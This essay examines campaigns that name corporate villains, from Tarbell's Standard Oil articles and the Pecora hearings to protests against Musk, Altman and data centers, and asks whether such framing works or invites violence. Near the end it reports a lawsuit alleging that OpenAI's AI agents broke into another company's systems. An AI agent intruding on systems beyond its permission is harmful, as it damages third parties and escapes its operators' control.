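Bergstrand and Jasper, in *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, draw on James Jasper's work with Michael Young and Elke Zuern on the characters in political stories. In this theory, a villain is malevolent and strong. Villains give people a clear target, turn vague worry into indignation and make a group feel more united. But these characters are also caricatures. Because a villain has to seem strong to be frightening, campaigners have a reason to exaggerate how much one executive controls, which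 would lead their supporters to expect too much from that executive's removal.

### The main campaigns

| Campaign | Person named | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Tarbell's articles on Standard Oil, 1902–1905 | John D. Rockefeller | Equal railroad rates for every oil company | The Supreme Court broke up the company in 1911 |
| The Pecora hearings, 1933–1934 | Charles Mitchell, J.P. Morgan Jr. and other bankers | A public account of what Wall Street had done | Mitchell resigned, and Congress passed three major laws |
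| Protests at Tesla showrooms, 2025 | Elon Musk | That people sell their Tesla cars and shares | Sales fell, and Musk left his government post |
| *The OpenAI Files*, 2025 | Sam Altman | Better leadership and governance at OpenAI | A nonprofit kept control of the company, with new conditions |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | Greg Brockman and Sam Altman | That people cancel ChatGPT | OpenAI changed its contract with the Pentagon |
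| Opposition to data centers, 2025–2026 | Usually nobody | That officials refuse or delay permits | Officials and companies blocked or delayed dozens of projects |

Every result in the last column came after the campaign began, but it's much harder to show that the campaign produced it.

### Rockefeller and Standard Oil

Tarbell, a journalist, published nineteen articles about Standard Oil in *McClure's Magazine* between 1902 and 1904. In the preface to the book version, *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1905), she explained that her editors had wanted to deal "concretely" with trusts, the giant combinations that controlled whole industries. They chose Standard Oil because it was the first trust and the others had copied its methods. Gamson recommended a similar approach ninety years later.

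The National Humanities Center's *On the Standard Oil Company* reproduces Ida Tarbell's main charge that Rockefeller had made secret deals with the railroads. The railroads gave his company rebates on its own shipments and paid it part of what they charged its rivals. Rockefeller replied in his memoirs that the company had received rebates but had given the railroads full value in return.

In July 1905 Tarbell published *John D. Rockefeller* (Tarbell, 1905), a study of his character. She argued that because he had so much influence over the country's colleges and churches, it was "the duty of the public to know" what sort of man he was. Gary Marcus makes nearly the same argument about Altman. But Tarbell also compared Rockefeller's face to a mummy's, after an illness had taken all his hair, and his appearance had no bearing on railroad rates.

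American Heritage says the articles led to the breakup of Standard Oil. Library of Congress (2022) is more careful and calls them "part of the story". Some evidence supports the stronger claim. Between 1904 and 1906, state and federal governments brought more than twenty lawsuits against the company, including the federal case that ended in the 1911 ruling. Rockefeller's biographer Ron Chernow, quoted in the Plain Dealer, says President Theodore Roosevelt had read the series.

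States had been suing Standard Oil since 1879, and in 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered it to break up its original trust, after which the company reorganized in New Jersey. Roosevelt began prosecuting a railroad trust in early 1902, months before Ida Tarbell's first article on Standard Oil. Tarbell probably made the federal case against the company more likely and more popular, but the case relied on an 1890 law and a president who already wanted to enforce it.

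The breakup of Standard Oil hardly punished Rockefeller. The Supreme Court split the company into 34 parts, but he kept his shares in them and became richer than ever as their price rose. The public attacks frightened him, though, and he hired bodyguards and kept a gun by his bed.

Standard Oil hired a full-time publicity man in 1906, and other companies made similar changes. Some historians therefore think journalists like Ida Tarbell helped big business in the long run by teaching it to manage public opinion. If so, a campaign can win in court and still leave companies better prepared for the next one.

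### The Pecora hearings

The Senate banking committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, in January 1933, after it had investigated the stock market for eleven months with little success. Pecora called famous bankers to testify because he knew the newspapers would cover them, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*.

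Ferdinand Pecora's first major success was his questioning of Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank. Mitchell admitted that he had earned more than $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold bank shares to a family member at a loss to avoid income tax. He resigned soon afterwards. Prosecutors then charged him with tax evasion, and a jury acquitted him in June 1933.

The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2023) quotes a history of congressional investigations, which concludes that Pecora's hearings "personalized the causes of the Depression" by producing "a string of villains". Congress passed the Securities Act and the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act in 1934. These laws made companies disclose information to investors, separated ordinary banking from selling securities, insured bank deposits and created a federal regulator for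 the stock market.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Man Who Busted the Banksters* credits the public outrage Pecora stirred up with producing reforms that bankers had previously blocked. The economist Barry Eichengreen doubts this in *Why no Glass-Steagall II?* (2013). He points out that Pecora had examined only one commercial bank before Glass-Steagall passed, and that the public paid more attention to Mitchell's taxes than to the conflicts of interest the law addressed. He thinks the focus on "a few bad apples" even weakened the case for reforming the whole system.

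Much of the law also predated the scandal. Members of Congress had proposed more than 100 bills for deposit insurance over the previous fifty years, and Senator Carter Glass had introduced a banking bill in January 1932. National City and Chase had already announced that they were closing the businesses the law would make them give up. Eichengreen compares 1933 with 2010, when he thinks the public was about as angry with bankers but Congress passed a weaker law. He attributes the difference to the severity of the Depression.

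His argument works better for Glass-Steagall than for the securities laws. Pecora's witnesses described banks selling bad investments to customers who knew little about them, and the securities laws required sellers to disclose more. The 1934 act passed after more than a year of hearings, and the public sent Congress hundreds of letters about it. I think Pecora probably affected those two laws, though the Depression would have produced some reform without him.

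VoxEU's *Is the New Deal in banking a guide for today?* raises another worry, that the anger helped to pass a bad law. Economists later found that securities sold by the banks' own affiliates were less likely to default than those sold by independent investment banks, and that banks with such affiliates were less likely to fail. But Glass would accept only a bill that separated commercial from investment banking, and Henry Steagall, his counterpart in the House, insisted on deposit insurance to protect small banks.

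Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal produces a law when someone has a proposal ready. The 1933 hearings fit this argument well, but the person with the proposal can be wrong. An angry public will have trouble noticing the mistake, particularly if it has been following one banker's taxes.

### Musk and the Tesla protests

In early 2025 Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House project to cut federal staff and spending. Nobody could vote him out, so protesters picketed Tesla showrooms and urged people to sell their cars and shares. The campaign, Tesla Takedown, had a vulnerable target in Alinsky's sense, because Tesla shares made up a large part of Musk's fortune and many Tesla buyers were Democrats.

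Tesla delivered 13 percent fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. But the company was also switching its factories to a new version of its best-selling car, and it faced more competition, especially from Chinese manufacturers.

In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, economists at Yale, tried to isolate the effect of Musk's politics by comparing sales in American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters. They estimated that if Musk had stayed out of partisan politics, Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83 percent. They also estimated that his partisanship raised other companies' electric and hybrid sales by 17 to 22 percent.

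Most of that period came before the first showroom protest, so the figure reflects how customers reacted to Musk rather than what the protests achieved. Many people had stopped buying Teslas without anyone organizing them.

In April Tesla reported a 71 percent fall in quarterly profit, and Musk told investors that he would soon spend much less time on government work. He left the government at the end of May. The protesters could fairly claim some credit, but as a special government employee Musk was limited to 130 days of work a year, so he was due to leave at about that time anyway. Federal job cuts continued after he left. In November Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could eventually be worth $1 trillion to him.

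The campaign against Musk doesn't seem to have changed any rule about business owners who hold government power. Patricia Fahy, a New York state senator, proposed ending Tesla's special permission to sell cars directly at five sites in the state. Her proposal would have hurt Musk, but it would not have restricted other billionaires who later take White House jobs.

### The OpenAI Files and the restructuring

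In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which they compiled from legal complaints, news reports, open letters and social media posts, most of them already public. According to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, the groups focused on Altman but also asked for better "governance structures and leadership integrity". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

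One of the complaints came from Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. When he left for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

In May 2025, a month before the report appeared, OpenAI dropped its plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, so the report's publication did not prompt that decision. OpenAI said at the time that it decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The nonprofit was still in charge when OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025.

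The law makes those two officials responsible for protecting a charity's assets, which gave them a power that critics lacked. They negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety questions, the directors must consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' interests, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. None of these conditions mentions Altman's honesty, and all of them would apply to his successor.

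The critics also lost on some points. OpenAI removed its limit on investors' returns, and nearly all the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the business, which makes one board less likely to challenge the other.

The complaints about Altman may have had some effect earlier. Officials who had followed the failed dismissal of 2023 had a reason to ask for stronger conditions. But in April 2025 former employees, law professors and others also objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that the plan would abandon the charity's legal purpose, an argument that would have applied equally under an honest chief executive. Since the officials heard both arguments, we can't tell from the outcome which one persuaded them.

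### QuitGPT

Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. One of its main complaints was that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that supports President Trump.

The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Sensor Tower, a market research company, estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Within days OpenAI added wording about domestic surveillance to the contract, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

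This is about the quickest concession any campaign against an AI company has won. But besides the users who complained, employees of OpenAI and its rivals had also objected to the Pentagon's terms. The concession also concerned the contract, which OpenAI could rewrite quickly, rather than Brockman's donations.

Brockman's political money is still a large part of the fight over regulation. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that he gave about $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that started with $140 million and supports AI-friendly candidates. AI company employees set up a rival, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and has much less to spend.

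### Data centers

Opponents of data centers mostly want a town council, county board or state regulator to reject projects. Brookings cites the research group Data Center Watch, which counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025.

The New Republic's count for the first half of 2026 was much lower. Both counts also combine projects that opponents stopped with ones they only delayed, and a company that loses in one county may build in another. Even so, the lower count is tens of billions of dollars.

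Opposition to data centers has also changed rules. By July 2026 local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 temporary bans on new data centers, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (2026). In August the governor of Texas told regulators to examine data centers more closely before connecting them to the power grid. The governor of Pennsylvania took AI data centers out of a program for faster permits and set new requirements on energy costs and the environment.

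On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Altman told *Time*, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least." Seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose one in their area, though only 8 percent of opponents live near one. Some of them probably oppose data centers because they have no other say over AI, since a town can refuse a building permit but has no power over how OpenAI tests its models.

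That is also the main limit on what these campaigns can achieve. Blocking a data center may protect a town's water and electricity bills, and if enough towns do it, AI development might slow down. But it doesn't make anyone test a model for longer or tell the truth to a safety board. The campaigns against executives address those problems more directly but have had less success, perhaps because campaigners can't reach anyone with the power to grant their demands.

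Recent government actions against AI companies are about what the companies did. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had allowed its AI agents to break into another company's systems, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. It has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The executives' honesty will matter a great deal when they testify, but the commission is investigating the companies' practices, not the executives' character.

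### The attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, four days after the New Yorker published its investigation, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, citing the criminal complaint, reports that a 20-year-old man did it, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside.

Federal prosecutors charged the man with explosives and weapons offenses, and San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder. Prosecutors said he had been carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and called for killing AI executives. His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him.

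There is little reason to blame the article for the attack, despite the timing. The New Yorker's reporters asked whether people could trust Altman, while the document, as prosecutors described it, was about extinction. Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2023 he, Amodei and others signed a statement that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Blaming those warnings for the attack would be just as careless, since millions of people have read them and not attacked anyone.

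In his blog post that day, Altman wrote that fear of AI was "justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the violence "morally wrong, and completely ineffectual". But he found the call for calm unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning of catastrophe. He also listed OpenAI's efforts against regulation, including lobbying against a California safety bill and supporting an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. He thought people were less likely to turn to violence if they believed they could control AI companies by voting.

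A few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center, and left a note that read "no data centers". So the movement against data centers, which seldom names executives, also had violence on its fringe. The councilor presumably had far less protection than Altman.

Attackers have also targeted property associated with an executive. During the 2025 protests, some people set fire to Tesla cars, showrooms and charging stations, though the organizers of Tesla Takedown said their campaign was nonviolent. The fires mostly threatened Tesla owners and employees.

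### Does moral language lead to violence?

In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence During Protests* (2018), Marlon Mooijman and colleagues used software to find moral language in 18 million tweets from the time of the 2015 Baltimore protests that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a black man whom police had injured in custody. People posted nearly twice as many moral tweets on days with violence as on peaceful days. The number of moral tweets in one hour also helped predict the number of arrests in the following hours.

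Mooijman and colleagues then ran experiments about protests against the far right. People who saw the issue as a moral one found violence more acceptable, but mainly when they believed many others shared their view. That could matter for AI, since an angry person on social media sees thousands of people who agree with him.

This research is hard to apply directly to the attack on Altman's home because it studied crowds in the street, not a man acting alone. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what protesters do. Something else, such as a new video or a rumor, might have increased both the violence and the moral language. The experiments measured how acceptable people found violence, but very few people who find it acceptable ever commit it.

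The study also didn't compare moral language about a person with moral language about a law or an industry. The surveys that linked contempt to sympathy for violence come closer to answering that question. Organizers can't control what a stranger does, but they can avoid publishing home addresses and give their supporters nonviolent things to do next.

### What these cases can't prove

People remember Tarbell and Pecora because big changes followed. Suppose reformers had run 50 campaigns against named villains and 50 against industries in general, and a law had followed five campaigns in each group. Naming a villain would not have made a law more likely. But a writer looking for colorful examples would find the five campaigns against villains that were followed by laws, and would probably never hear about the other 45.

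Campaigners also choose targets partly for their vulnerability, as Alinsky advised, so the executives they name will often be in trouble already. Mitchell's bank was a symbol of the crash before Pecora called him, and Tesla was losing Democratic customers before anyone picketed a showroom. When such an executive falls or the law changes, the campaign may have caused it, or the same thing might have happened without it.

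Campaigns against data centers also don't show that campaigns do better without a villain. Data center opponents have a known site and a council that can refuse it. Supporters of an AI safety law have neither, whether or not anyone is angry at Altman. A fairer test would compare similar towns with similar proposed data centers, some where opponents campaigned against the company's chief executive and others where they talked only about water and electricity.
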